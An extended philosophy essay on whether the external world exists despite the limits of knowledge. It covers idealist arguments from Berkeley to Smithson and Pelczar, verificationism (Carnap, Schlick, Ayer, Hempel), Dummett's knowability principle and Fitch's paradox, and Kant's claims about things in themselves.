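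Many philosophers think that people can know things without being certain of them, so they will not want to go as far as Miller's last claim, which seems too strong. Nobody can measure the height of a mountain exactly, but surveyors can tell that a laser measurement comes closer than a walker's guess. Miller might answer that surveyors compare measurements only with other measurements, never with the mountain itself. But this answer assumes that seeing a mountain does not put anyone in touch with it.

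Direct realists deny that assumption. Frey (2015), in *Berkeley's Puzzle*, reviews a debate between John Campbell and Quassim Cassam, who agree that we perceive a world independent of our minds but disagree about how. Cassam thinks that experience represents things. Campbell thinks that seeing a tree is a more basic relation to the tree, and that the tree itself is part of the experience. If Campbell is right, Berkeley is wrong to ask how we could compare an inner image with an outer tree, because there is no inner image. A sceptic can still ask how I know that I am seeing a tree and not having a perfect hallucination of one. But a realist can reject step 1 by explaining how knowledge of external things is *possible*, without convincing a sceptic that we have it.

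Smithson (2017), in *A New Epistemic Argument for Idealism*, states the traditional argument more exactly. He defines idealism as the claim that truths about ordinary objects supervene on truths about human experience, both actual and possible, so two worlds cannot differ in their tables unless they also differ in what someone experiences, or would experience in some ordinary situation. Realists typically think that all our experiences, actual and possible, could be just as they are even if a demon caused them and there were no tables. Traditional idealists say that if realists were right about this, experience could not justify any belief about tables. Since experience obviously does justify many such beliefs, they conclude that realism is false.

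Smithson reports that few philosophers now accept this argument, and he describes three ways in which realists resist it:

- Vogel says that material objects best explain our experience.
- Keith DeRose says that what counts as knowing depends on the context, so that a demon may matter in a philosophy seminar but not when someone asks whether there is any milk.
- James Pryor says that if I seem to see a hand, I am justified in believing that there is one unless I have some reason for doubt, and that I need not rule out demons first.

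Smithson is an idealist himself, but he finds all of these replies plausible. He therefore tries a different argument.

### What would we say if there were a demon?

Smithson imagines that we visit an Oracle who knows everything and never lies. The Oracle tells us that a demon causes all our experiences and that there are no material objects. At first we are shocked and say things like "We don't have bodies after all!" But we still have to buy groceries and get to work, and within minutes we are again saying that there is an apple in the kitchen. People normally give up a belief when they learn that it is false. Smithson thinks we would go on talking about apples because our beliefs about apples would still be true. If so, the truth of those beliefs never depended on what lies behind our experience.

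Smithson considers two ways for a realist to explain the same behaviour. The first is that we are speaking loosely, as people do when they say they have butterflies in their stomach. But if a child asks how they know the butterflies are not moths, they will explain that they did not mean it literally, and he thinks nobody would take back a remark about a chair in this way. The second is that our words have changed their meaning. If we moved to Twin Earth and stayed for years, our word "water" would probably come to refer to the liquid there. But after visiting the Oracle, we are in the same surroundings as before and use our words in the same way, and we need not have decided to mean anything new by them.

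The first explanation is better than Smithson allows. People say that the sun is rising although they know that the Earth is turning, and they will say so if asked whether the sun really moves. Similarly, after the Oracle's report, someone at a bus stop might say, "No, there isn't really a bus, but I'll be late if I miss it." Smithson expects that people would not talk like this in everyday life, and he may be right, but it is hard to be confident how we would react to such strange news.

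A realist could also say, as Chalmers does, that our words would refer to whatever in the demon's mind plays the part of apples and buses. Smithson replies by imagining a simple physical world made up of many particles, and then a second world in which only a few particles produce all the same experiences. One of these few has a separate property to record the mass of each particle in the first world, another has properties that record their positions, and so on. Smithson thinks that nothing in the second world could be a table, so even realists like Chalmers must say that its inhabitants are wrong about tables. But Chalmers could answer that if these properties affect one another in the right pattern, there are tables in that world, although they are very unlike what its inhabitants imagine.

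Even if Smithson is right about how we use the word "apple", his argument would not show that there is no external world, because the Oracle's story contains a demon outside our minds. It would show that our beliefs about apples do not depend on what exists outside our minds. If worlds M and N match in all possible ordinary experiences but only M contains matter, Smithson's view implies that both contain apples.

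### Can idealists start from the claim that we know?

Sceptics will say that step 2 of Berkeley's argument assumes that they are wrong. An idealist can reply that everyone has to start from some assumption, and that it is more obvious that we know about tables than that any sceptical argument is sound. *Intuitionist anti skepticism evidence and disagreement* (2025) discusses Michael Bergmann's defence of this kind of reply. Bergmann thinks that how things seem to us is evidence. If I seem to see a gold-coloured lamp nearby, it may also seem to me that this experience is accurate and gives me good reason to believe the lamp is there. Bergmann counts that second impression as evidence too.

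But most people also think the lamp would still be there if every mind disappeared. The idealist defends the common belief that we know about lamps by giving up another common belief, that lamps do not depend on minds. A realist can keep both beliefs by rejecting step 1, a philosopher's theory about what knowledge requires that seems much less obvious than either of them.

Probabilities show how much depends on what a person already believes. Suppose someone is certain of step 1. In every possibility they take seriously, if people know that there are tables, tables depend on minds. So they cannot consistently think it more probable that people know about tables than that tables depend on minds:

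probability that people know about tables ≤ probability that tables depend on minds

Someone who accepts step 1 and thinks there is a 10% chance that tables depend on minds can give at most a 10% chance to anyone's knowing about tables. To think knowledge more likely than that, they must also think it more likely that tables depend on minds. A sceptic and an idealist can both accept step 1 consistently, so it does not settle which of them is right.

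Berkeley sometimes recommended idealism for its advantages. In section 96 of the *Treatise* he says that even people who find his proofs inconclusive have reason to wish they were sound, because many sceptical doubts disappear without matter. In section 133 he expects readers to accept a world of spirits and ideas even as a hypothesis, partly because it would silence sceptics for ever. But these advantages are no evidence that idealism is true, just as the fact that someone would be glad to find a lost wallet in the car is no evidence that it is there. Berkeley did not rely on the advantages alone, since he thought he had already proved that matter is impossible.

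### What recent idealists say tables are

John Foster argued in *A World for Us* (2008) that realism puts the physical world too far from our experience for it to be the world we live in. He proposed that facts about human sensory experience make up the physical world. Our experiences are organised as if they were of a single world in space and time, and for Foster this organisation creates such a world. He added that God organises our experiences and intends things to appear to us this way. He thought this makes the world objective rather than just a shared illusion.

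Pelczar's *Phenomenalism* (2022) develops Mill's view of matter without appealing to God. On his view, a rock is just a tendency for people to have rock-like experiences in suitable circumstances. Simon, in *Sensorama*, explains that Pelczar gave a similar account of space and time, and even of selves, in an earlier book.

Pelczar's main arguments depend less on scepticism than on simplicity. Riley (2023), in *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, describes two, both modelled on well-known arguments for materialism. The regularity argument is that phenomenalism explains and predicts the order in our experience with fewer assumptions than its rivals need. The correspondence argument is that every physical thing has a matching possibility of experience. Riley, who is sympathetic to Mill, rejects both. He thinks that phenomenalism describes the order in our experience without explaining it, and that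 the correspondence follows from phenomenalism and so cannot support it. A realist can accept the correspondence too. Wherever there is a fire, anyone nearby would tend to feel warm, but the fire may produce this tendency.

Pelczar also has to say whose experiences count, since nobody perceives most rocks. He describes an ideal world with enough observers to occupy every point of view from which anything could be perceived. Riley objects that this does not explain why actual people looking at the same thing from the same place usually agree about it. Riley thinks both realists and phenomenalists have to explain this agreement by the similarity of our nervous systems.

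Yetter-Chappell (2025), in *The view from everywhere*, keeps more of Berkeley's view. She agrees with him that something outside us must sustain things while we are not perceiving them and account for the regularity of what we perceive. But she thinks it does not need most of God's attributes and would not be a god in any recognisable sense. On her view, reality is one vast unified consciousness that binds together experiences of every object from every perspective. She compares it to a tapestry woven from threads of experience. When I look at a tree, my mind shares some of these threads. The tree is therefore not hidden behind my experience, and does not stop existing when I look away.

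### How much do idealists know?

Smithson thinks that idealists gain an advantage over realists only if they let ordinary standards of evidence decide which experiences matter, which he calls the Deference Principle. According to this principle, a claim about an object's colour, shape or similar features is true if and only if ordinary people would judge it true, given all the possible experiences that they consider relevant. For example, a stick half under water looks bent, but it feels straight and looks straight out of the water. Anyone who knew all this would judge that the stick is straight, so by this principle it is straight. In *Idealism and Illusions*, Smithson argues that realists, not idealists, have trouble distinguishing illusion from reality.

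Smithson compares objects to games. If people knew all about the rules, aims and history of chess and judged it to be a game, they could not be wrong. But real people never have all the relevant experiences of an object, so he accepts that they can be mistaken.

In one of his own examples, whether the far side of a book is blue depends on what people would see if they walked round it or held a mirror behind it. Two worlds could match in every experience anyone has had so far, and the far side could be blue in one and red in the other. According to the traditional argument, experience cannot justify a belief if the experience could be the same while the belief was false. If that is correct, someone who has seen only the front of the book cannot be justified in believing the back is blue, even if idealism is true.

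Idealists will reply that past experience is a good but fallible guide. They can add that they infer only more experiences of a familiar kind, which they can check by turning the book round. This gives them some advantage over a realist who infers matter that nobody experiences. But once idealists allow that fallible evidence can justify belief, they cannot object to realism simply because realists might be wrong.

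The same difficulty affects predictions. Berkeley admits in section 107 of the *Treatise* that scientists who make deductions from the laws of nature assume that God always acts uniformly, and that we cannot evidently know this. If Pelczar is right that a rock is a tendency, we have to learn about rocks the way we learn whether a coin is biased, by inferring it from the tosses we have seen. That inference can be wrong, because a fair coin may land heads ten times in a row.

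Other minds are a greater problem for Berkeley, because he thinks we know about them only by inference. In section 145 he says that we perceive certain motions and changes and take them as signs of agents like ourselves. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, sets out the causal reasoning behind this. Every idea is caused by a mind, and many of my ideas do not depend on my will, so another mind must cause them. Dreams cast doubt on the last step, because my own mind seems to produce them even though I do not choose them.

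Even if the reasoning is sound, the only other mind might be God's. Berkeley says in section 147 that when another person moves, only God can make me perceive the movement. So if a friend waves to me, God gives me the experience of seeing it, and could have done so even if the friend didn't exist. Berkeley answers that the order in our experience makes life possible and shows that God is good. Henkel takes this as meant to reassure us that God is not deceiving us about other people, and replies that a cruel being would also need to give us orderly experience. A torturer has to keep the victim alive and lucid, and could make the torture worse by convincing the victim that loved ones are suffering too.

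Berkeley therefore relies on an inference to causes he does not perceive, much as Locke did. He can reply, as Philonous did to Hylas, that the notion of matter contains a contradiction and the notion of a mind does not. But then he rejects matter because of the contradiction, and the argument from scepticism adds little.

Buddhist idealists disagreed about other minds as well. Dharmakirti wrote a treatise to prove that other minds exist, and Henkel thinks he avoided Berkeley's difficulty. But Ratnakirti, a later member of the same tradition, wrote a "Disproof of the Existence of Other Minds", and Henkel finds Ratnakirti's objection much harder to answer.

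Foster and Yetter-Chappell face a version of the problem even about tables. On Foster's view, the world is real only because God intends it to appear to us, so I would have to know about God's intentions to rule out a mere illusion. On Yetter-Chappell's view, my experience of a tree is accurate only when it shares threads with the tapestry. A sceptic can ask how I know that it does, since a hallucination might seem the same. Yetter-Chappell can reply that we know about the tree directly when our experience is accurate, but that is also Campbell's reply.

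An idealist could rule out error by saying that a table is just my present experience of it. I would then know everything about the table, but it would disappear whenever I blinked, and nobody else could see it.

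## Can there be truths that no one could know?

Some philosophers have tried to argue from the limits of knowledge to conclusions about what exists by using claims about language. They hold that a sentence has meaning only if experience could count for or against it, or that it is true only if somebody could recognise that it is. If either view is right, a sceptic who says that nobody could find out whether there is an external world may unintentionally be committed to saying that the claim that there is one is meaningless or not true.

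### Carnap's two geographers

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to meet the standards of empirical science. In *The Meaning Criterion* (1928), he argued that a statement has "factual content" if we can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its negation, even if we don't know how to test it. Nobody knows how to find a shade of red that terrifies everyone who sees it, but we can describe what seeing one would be like, so the claim that such a shade exists has factual content. By contrast, suppose someone claims that the god Jupiter is sitting in a cloud, but that neither the cloud's appearance nor anything else would reveal him. Carnap thought this claim, though grammatical, has no more content than "Berlin horse blue".

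Carnap then imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They will agree about whether it is there, and about its position, shape and height. They disagree only as philosophers. The realist says the mountain is also real in itself, and the idealist says only their perceptions of it are real. Neither can suggest an experiment that would support one view over the other. Carnap concluded that neither view is false, because neither has any meaning. He guessed that the realist is really expressing a feeling, such as that the mountain resists our will.

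Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, reached the same conclusion in a dispute with the physicist Max Planck, his doctoral supervisor. According to Shaffer's *Introduction* to their exchange, Planck held that scientists must presuppose a real external world, since science would otherwise be purely subjective. Schlick replied in *Positivism and Realism* (1932) that a sentence has meaning only if its truth would make a difference that someone could in principle verify. Suppose somebody says that every electron has a nucleus that never has any outside effects. The speaker has to admit that nothing would be different without these nuclei, so Schlick concluded that the speaker has not told us anything. But he thought it meaningful to say that there is a mountain 3,000 metres high on the far side of the moon, although nobody at the time could go and look.

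Schlick distinguished two uses of the phrase "external world". In everyday life it means mountains, trees, animals and other people, and he thought it absurd to deny that these exist. We can say that the castle in the park was there last night, even if nobody saw it, because nobody could have built it since then and its condition shows that it is centuries old. In this sense, things plainly exist independently of us. But some philosophers mean a further reality behind all this, whose presence or absence would make no difference to anyone's experience. Schlick considered the claim that such a world exists meaningless rather than false ("what you say asserts nothing at all!"), and thought it equally meaningless to deny it.

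Ayer brought these ideas to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, the book caused a great deal of controversy, partly by its sweeping dismissal of metaphysics. His example was a newly discovered painting that may be by Goya. Experts can settle whether Goya painted it by comparing it with other works and looking through old records. If they then argue about whether the painting is a set of ideas in someone's mind or exists outside all minds, examining the canvas or the records will not help, and Ayer thought that they were no longer arguing about anything.

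Verificationism does not support denying that there is an external world. If "there is an external world" is meaningless, putting "it is not true that" in front of it does not produce a true statement. Verificationists must also reject scepticism, because if the sentence is meaningless, there is nothing for anyone to be ignorant of.

### Were the verificationists neutral?

Schlick's critics complained that he accepted the physical world only in words. He held that we can translate a statement about a body into a statement about which sensations would occur under which conditions. But people in worlds M and N, which seem exactly the same although only M contains matter, would have the same sensations under the same conditions. So, on his view, "there is a castle in the park" would be true in both worlds or in neither, which is what an idealist such as Mill would say. Schlick thought that Berkeley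 had not denied that bodies exist, but had only tried to explain what we mean when we say they do.

He answered his critics by asking how they would verify that the castle has the further kind of reality they meant. This answer is fair only if meaning depends on verification, which the critics dispute. Friedl, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Young Carnap*, likewise argues that Carnap's early position was neither neutral nor stable, and conceded something to both realism and idealism. If Friedl is right, verificationists may have been closer to idealism about castles than they admitted. But they would still have had no grounds for saying that nothing exists beyond experience.

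The theory also has odd results for other minds. Suppose two people look at a piece of green paper and agree in everything they say about its colour. We might still wonder whether it looks the same to both. Schlick replied that "it looks the same to both" can mean only that their words and behaviour agree, because nobody can compare two people's experiences directly. Most people will think they understand the question, and that Schlick has replaced it with an easier one.

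### Stating the criterion exactly

Verificationists found it hard to say which sentences their criterion of meaning excluded. Carl Hempel, who sympathised with them, describes their main attempts in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). They first required that a finite number of observations could prove the sentence. But no finite number of observations could prove a law of nature that covers every case, so all such laws would be meaningless. "There are unicorns" would have meaning, because seeing one would prove it, but "there are no unicorns" would not, because no set of sightings could prove it. Requiring instead that observations could *disprove* the sentence reverses this result. Hempel insisted that a good criterion must treat a sentence and its denial alike, since if one is true or false, so is the other. A verificationist who accepts this cannot call realism meaningless and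 its denial true.

Ayer tried a weaker requirement. A sentence has meaning if, with the help of other premises, we can deduce from it an observation that does not follow from those premises alone. This turned out to admit everything. "The absolute is perfect" was a stock example of metaphysical nonsense, but if we add the premise "if the absolute is perfect, this apple is red", we can deduce that the apple is red. In 1946 Ayer therefore required the added premises to be true by definition or testable themselves. The logician Alonzo Church soon found a way round this too:

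1. Take three unrelated observations: the apple is red, the pear is green, and the cat is asleep.
2. Form the premise "either the apple is not red and the pear is green, or the cat is asleep and the absolute is not perfect".
3. This premise is testable, because if we add that the apple is red, it follows that the cat is asleep.
4. If we add instead that the absolute is perfect, it follows that the pear is green.
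5. So "the absolute is perfect" has meaning by Ayer's new standard.

Church's general result was that any sentence whatever, or else its denial, would pass.

Hempel suggested calling a sentence meaningful if we can translate it into a language whose basic words all stand for observable things. But even "temperature" is hard to define in such a language. We might define "the stone has a temperature of 20 degrees" as "if a thermometer touches the stone, the thermometer reads 20". On the simplest logical reading of "if", this is true of any stone that no thermometer touches, so such a stone would have every temperature at once. Hempel therefore allowed looser connections between theory and observation. He concluded that the meaning of a scientific statement depends on its logical relations to all the other statements in the language. For example, the claim that the microbe causing tuberculosis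 is rod-shaped implies nothing about what we will see until we add a theory of how microscopes work.

The criterion may also be meaningless by its own standard, since observation could not confirm it and it does not seem to be true by definition. Hempel answered that it is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", and so neither true nor false. We should judge it by how well it fits clear cases and how much it helps us understand science. This saves the criterion from refuting itself, but realists who think they understand the difference between M and N can then decline the proposal.

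Carnap later took a similar view of the external world. In a 1950 essay, he distinguished questions we ask within a way of talking from questions about whether to talk that way. "Is there a table in the next room?" is a question of the first kind, and we answer it by looking. "Are there really any material things?" can only be a practical question about whether to go on using the language of things. Gabriel explains in *Carnap, pseudo-problems, and ontological questions* that Carnap dismissed such questions as pseudo-problems only when people treat them as theoretical. People may accept the language of things if they find it useful, or use another if they don't, but neither choice amounts to discovering that there is no matter.

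### Dummett on truth and recognition

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, was concerned more with what makes a meaningful sentence true than with which sentences have meaning. In a 1959 paper he discussed the sentence "Jones was brave", said of a man who died without ever facing danger. We might take it to mean that if Jones had faced danger, he would have acted bravely. But suppose nothing anyone could learn about Jones would show whether he would have. A realist may say he was still either brave or not. Dummett asked what could make either answer true.

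Over the following decades he gave a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a sentence is to know what it would be for it to be true.
2. People must be able to show this knowledge in the way they use the sentence, since otherwise nobody could learn it from other speakers.
3. They show it by accepting the sentence when they recognise that it is true.
4. If a sentence could be true although nobody could ever recognise that it was, nothing in the way people used it would show that they knew what its being true would be.
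5. So if we understand a sentence, it cannot be true without anyone's being able to recognise that it is.

Realists usually reject step 3. We also show that we understand a sentence by drawing conclusions from it and by using its words correctly elsewhere. Someone who can tell brave people from cowards, and who understands "if he had faced danger", seems to have what they need to understand the sentence about Jones. Dummett would ask how this person shows that they understand the whole sentence in just the cases where no evidence could bear on it. But asking people to show separately that they understand each sentence may be too much, since they constantly understand sentences they have never heard.

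Dummett's conclusion leads to the knowability principle, that every truth could be known by someone. Logicians write it as follows, where Kp means that someone at some time knows p, and ◇ means "it is possible that":

p → ◇Kp, for every p

It matters a great deal who counts as the "someone" who could know a truth. If God counts, many realists will accept the principle, and it will have no bearing on the limits of human knowledge. If the principle instead meant that only what people actually find out could be true, there would be nothing left to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), defenders of the principle want something between the two, but it is hard to say exactly what they mean by "could be known".

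### Using the principle against the external world

Suppose that the principle is true and that scepticism is too. It seems to follow that there is no external world:

1. If there is an external world, someone could know that there is.
2. Nobody could know that there is an external world.
3. So there is no external world.

This is valid, and step 1 is the kind of linking premise that an argument from ignorance lacks. But the sceptic also says that nobody could know that there is *no* external world, and the principle applies to that claim as well:

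4. If there is no external world, someone could know that there is none.
5. Nobody could know that there is no external world.
6. So it is not true that there is no external world.

Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other. If p is "there is an external world", the principle and scepticism together imply both not-p and not-not-p.

Dummett preferred intuitionistic logic, which mathematicians developed for the view that a mathematical statement is true only if we could prove it. Intuitionists do not allow the step from not-not-p to p, so they can accept line 6 without saying that there is an external world. But this does not remove the contradiction, because not-not-p still contradicts not-p, and intuitionists reject contradictions too.

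So people who accept the knowability principle must reject scepticism about the external world, which was the premise that was supposed to show that there is no external world. They could keep line 2 and reject only line 5, but the usual reasons for line 2 also support line 5.

The problem also appears in worlds M and N. In M, "there is an external world" is a truth that nobody could know, and in N, so is "there is no external world". The principle rules out both worlds as the sceptic describes them, so it gives us no reason to think that we live in N.

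### Fitch's proof

Logicians also have a famous argument that the principle is false whatever we think about matter. Suppose that someone cooked a pot of rice last night without counting the grains. The number of grains was either even or odd, and nobody will ever know which. Say it was even. Then this sentence is true: "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was." Someone could have counted the grains and learned that the number was even, but then the second half of the sentence would have been false. So although the sentence is true, nobody could have known it.

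Frederic Fitch, an American logician, published a general form of this reasoning in 1963. Let p be any statement, such as "the number was even":

1. Every truth could be known: p → ◇Kp, for every p.
2. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it: p and not-Kp.
3. Line 2 is then itself a truth, so by line 1 someone could know it: ◇K(p and not-Kp).
4. Suppose that someone does know it: K(p and not-Kp).
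5. A person who knows that two things are so knows each of them: Kp and K(not-Kp).
6. Nobody can know anything false, so the second half of line 5 implies not-Kp. That gives both Kp and not-Kp, which is a contradiction.
7. So nobody knows it: not-K(p and not-Kp).
8. Lines 4 to 7 depend only on logic and on what knowledge is, so line 7 could not have been otherwise: not-◇K(p and not-Kp).
9. Line 8 contradicts line 3. So if line 1 is true, line 2 is false, whatever p is: no truth is unknown.
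10. So every truth is known: p → Kp, for every p.

The conclusion is plainly false, since nobody will ever know about the rice. Kearns's version of Berkeley's tree argument has much the same structure, with "conceives" in place of "knows".

Fitch had learned of the proof in 1945 from an anonymous referee, and sixty years later scholars discovered that the referee was Church. Fitch did not think it paradoxical. He was trying to define what is valuable for a person by what the person would want if they knew certain truths, and he needed to set aside truths that nobody could know. In 1976 W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered the result and used it against verificationism. Timothy Williamson calls it an embarrassment for certain philosophers, not a paradox, because it was never common sense that every truth could be known. Others find it suspicious that such a short proof can derive the absurd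 claim that we know every truth from the modest claim that we could know every truth.

Few of them blame the assumptions about knowledge. Robert Nozick denied line 5, but Williamson and others have shown that versions of the proof work without it. Replacing "knows" with "rationally believes" also makes little difference.

The truths that Fitch's proof shows to be unknowable are partly about our own ignorance. The proof does not show that there are unknowable truths about matter. But if the knowability principle has exceptions, anyone who uses it to argue that there is no external world must explain why "there is an external world" is not one of them.

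### The intuitionist reply

Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an intuitionist can accept Fitch's proof as far as line 9 and still reject line 10. Suppose that p is true. By line 9, it cannot be that nobody ever knows p (not-not-Kp). A classical logician concludes that someone knows p, but an intuitionist does not. Intuitionists can even say that not every truth is known, as long as they do not say that some truth is unknown, since the two statements are equivalent in classical logic but not in theirs. Dummett eventually took "if p, then not-not-Kp" to be the best statement of his own view, and accepted its consequences.

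Some of those consequences are hard to believe. Intuitionists who accept this statement must also accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. In the rice example, if nobody ever knows that the number was even, then it was not even, and if nobody ever knows that it was *not* even, then it is not true that it was not even. So intuitionists who say that nobody ever knows either way contradict themselves, as Philip Percival pointed out in 1990. They can say only that not every statement gets decided, and they cannot give the rice as an example, even after somebody has eaten it. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that we have no reason to prefer this to the ordinary way of admitting our ignorance.

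The intuitionist's position is more attractive in mathematics. If a statement is true only when we could prove it, we can show that it is false by showing that no proof is possible. But whether a pot of rice holds an even number of grains does not seem to depend on anybody's counting them. David DeVidi and Graham Solomon reply that someone who explains truth in terms of knowledge should expect and welcome such consequences.

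A denier who argues from ignorance needs the principle that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. It implies that if nobody ever knows that there is an external world, there is none. But it also implies that if nobody ever knows that there is *no* external world, it is not true that there is none. This makes the sceptic's earlier contradiction worse, because intuitionists who accept the principle must reject even the modest claim that nobody will in fact ever know whether there is an external world.

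### Restricting the principle

Other defenders of the principle have tried to exclude the sentences that cause trouble. Neil Tennant limits it to what he calls Cartesian statements, which we can suppose someone knows without contradiction. Fitch's sentence is not Cartesian, since lines 4 to 6 derive a contradiction from the supposition that somebody knows it. Critics call the restriction ad hoc because it excludes exactly the counterexamples. Tennant answers that the real dispute with realists was about whether a truth could be unknowable because of its subject matter, not just because of its logical form.

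This is a reasonable answer, but it does not help a sceptic who wants to conclude that there is no external world. We can suppose without contradiction that someone knows there is an external world, or that someone knows there is not. Both statements are therefore Cartesian, and Tennant's principle contradicts scepticism in the same way as the unrestricted one.

Williamson tried to show that even Tennant's principle is inconsistent. Suppose a piece of Roman pottery is buried at a certain spot, but nobody ever finds out. Let n be the number of books now on my desk, and consider the sentence "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, n is even". The second half is true on the simplest logical reading of "if", because nobody ever knows about the pottery. If someone could know the whole sentence, then n could be even. But a particular number cannot be even in one situation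 and odd in another, so n *is* even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd. Tennant replies that one of the two sentences is not Cartesian. If n is 13, then anyone's knowing the first sentence would imply that 13 is even, which he counts as a logical contradiction.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno found a different difficulty. They add two assumptions to Tennant's principle, that whatever someone could know is true, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Suppose that p is true but nobody ever knows it. By Tennant's principle, someone could know p. That person would know that they knew it, so someone could know that p is known. By the first assumption, p *is* known, which contradicts what we supposed. Tennant agrees that his principle should include something like the first assumption. But that assumption is plausible only if "could know"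 means that people could find something out without changing the facts, and finding out about the rice would change at least the fact that nobody knows about it.

In 2001, Dummett proposed a different restriction, applying the principle only to "basic" statements and explaining the truth of complex statements in terms of simpler ones. "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, "something is red" is true if some particular thing is red, and so on. Fitch's sentence is complex, so Dummett's principle does not imply that anyone could know it. Tennant objects that this excludes far too much, since people can obviously know many complex statements.

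Dummett's version gives the denier a better chance than Tennant's. "There is an external world" is an existence claim, so it is true only if some particular statement is true, such as "this table exists outside all minds". If such statements are basic and nobody could know any of them, none of them is true and there is no external world. But "there is no external world" is a negation, so the principle does not require that anyone could know it, and the contradiction with scepticism seems to disappear.

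However, Dummett did not say exactly which statements are basic, and "exists outside all minds" looks like a complex description, since it means that the table does *not* depend on any mind. He also understood "not" as intuitionists do, so that to establish not-p is to show that nobody could ever establish p. On this understanding, anyone who showed that nobody could know of an external thing would thereby know that there are no external things, and scepticism would again be false.

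### Knowing about a situation from outside it

Dorothy Edgington's 1985 proposal depends on the difference between the situation a person is in and the situation they know about. While my tooth is still in my mouth, I can know that I would be in pain if a dentist pulled it out. Edgington suggests that someone in a different possible situation could similarly know about ours. Her principle says that if p is true in our actual situation, then in some possible situation someone knows that p is true in our actual situation. Nobody in our situation can know both that the number of grains was even and that nobody ever knows it. But a possible person who counted the grains might know that both are true in our situation.

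Williamson asks how that person could think about our situation in particular. If they say "actually", they refer to their own situation, and nothing connects them causally with ours. Edgington replies that this kind of knowledge is possible when the two situations share the relevant history. For example, everything might have happened as it did until the cook reached for the pot, but the cook might then have counted the grains. The cook could think, "If I had not counted them, the number would still have been even, and nobody would ever have known." This seems a natural thing to know, and it describes our situation quite well. Williamson can reply that it describes many other situations equally well, including some that differ from ours in small details, such as whether the cook dropped a spoon.

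Edgington's principle also provides no easy way to argue from scepticism to the denial of an external world. If no possible person could know whether our situation includes an external world, then applying the principle first to p and then to not-p leads to the same contradiction as before. A sceptic could avoid the contradiction by claiming only that nobody *in our situation* could know. But the principle would still allow that someone in a different situation knows that our world contains matter.

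### Recent work

According to the May 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no consensus about whether Fitch's proof goes wrong, or where. The encyclopedia describes forthcoming work by Zachary Goodsell, John Hawthorne and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, who think that the proof fails as an argument against verificationism if we adopt Church's later logic and theory of propositions. But they also offer two new arguments against verificationism that they think work in Church's framework.

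Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, blocks the proof at line 3. Fan takes propositions to be things that people can grasp, and argues that people may be able to grasp each of two propositions without being able to grasp the two joined by "and". If so, the principle may apply to p and to not-Kp separately but not to "p and not-Kp", and line 3 does not follow from line 1.

The same idea solves a less familiar puzzle, due to Lloyd Humberstone. Suppose that for every truth, either Ann or Bob knows it. It seems to follow that one of them knows every truth. If Ann did not know some truth p and Bob did not know some truth q, then "p and q" would be true, but neither of them could know it. Fan describes a model with only two propositions, p and q, both true. Ann knows only p and Bob knows only q, so each true proposition is known by one of them, but neither knows both. "p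 and q" is not a counterexample because the model does not count it as a proposition.

Fan argues that this restriction is not ad hoc, because it comes from a general view of what propositions are. The view is believable for a sentence made by joining a billion others, which no human could grasp. It is much less believable for "the number of grains was even, and nobody ever knows that it was", which most people seem to grasp at once.

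A denier might try to use Fan's idea to avoid the contradiction with scepticism. If people could grasp the proposition that there is an external world, but not the proposition that there is none, the knowability principle would apply only to the first. The sceptic's claim that nobody could know that there is an external world would then imply that there is none, while our inability to know that there is none would not imply that there is one. But the denier would be asserting something that, on this view, nobody can grasp.

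## Can Kant say anything about things he calls unknowable?

Many readers have accused Kant, too, of asserting things that we could not know if his own view were right. He held that we know nothing about things in themselves, his term for things as they are apart from how we experience them. But he also said that they exist and that they are not in space or time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism* gives these claims short names:

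- Existence: there are things in themselves.
- Humility: we know nothing about things in themselves.
- Non-spatiality: things in themselves are not in space or time.

Kant held that tables and trees are appearances, meaning things as they appear to us. He did not consider them illusions, and he held that appearances really are in space. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he considers a rainbow in a sunny shower. He accepts that we can call the rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the real thing, but argues that the raindrops, their round shape and even the space they fall through are also appearances of something we do not know.

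Kant can say that things in themselves are not in space without denying the external world, because they would exist whether or not anyone experienced them. But he also says that we cannot know these things, so we can ask whether he inferred that they are not in space from our not knowing whether they are.

Humility and Non-spatiality seem to conflict. Someone who says they have no idea what is in a locked box should not add that there is no coin in it. In the second edition, Kant wrote that merely saying what a thing is not, without being able to say what it is, does not yet amount to genuine knowledge of it. This suggests that Humility covers only the positive features of things in themselves. If so, the two claims are consistent, but Kant still needs a reason for Non-spatiality. A person who has never opened the box might have a reason to say it holds no coin, for example that the box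 is too small. Kant thought he had found his reason by asking how we come to know about space.

### Space as the form of our experience

Two of Kant's terms matter here. An intuition is a direct awareness of a particular thing, and we know something a priori if we know it without relying on experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We do not get our idea of space from experience. To experience two things as outside me and beside each other, I must already be able to represent space.
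2. We can think of space with nothing in it, but we cannot represent there being no space at all. So space is a condition of outer things appearing to us.
3. We represent only one space, and what we call different spaces are parts of it. So "space" is not a general concept like "dog", which applies to many separate things. It is an intuition.
4. Geometry contains necessary truths about space, such as that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Experience could teach us only that this has held so far, and we cannot extract it from the concepts of a line and a triangle.
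5. We can know such truths in advance of meeting any object only if space is the form in which our own minds arrange what the senses receive.
6. So space is only the form of our outer experience, and not a feature of things in themselves.

Kant thought we can know about triangles in advance because their form comes from us, much as a baker who owns only a star-shaped cutter can be sure that every biscuit will be a star. To get to step 6, he added that nobody can intuit a feature of a thing before the thing exists. He concluded that if we intuit space a priori, it cannot be a feature of things in themselves.

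### The neglected alternative

A baker's star-shaped cutter explains why the biscuits are star-shaped, but the dough may have been star-shaped already. Likewise, space may be the form of our experience and also a feature of things in themselves. Critics say that Kant overlooked this possibility, which they call the neglected alternative.

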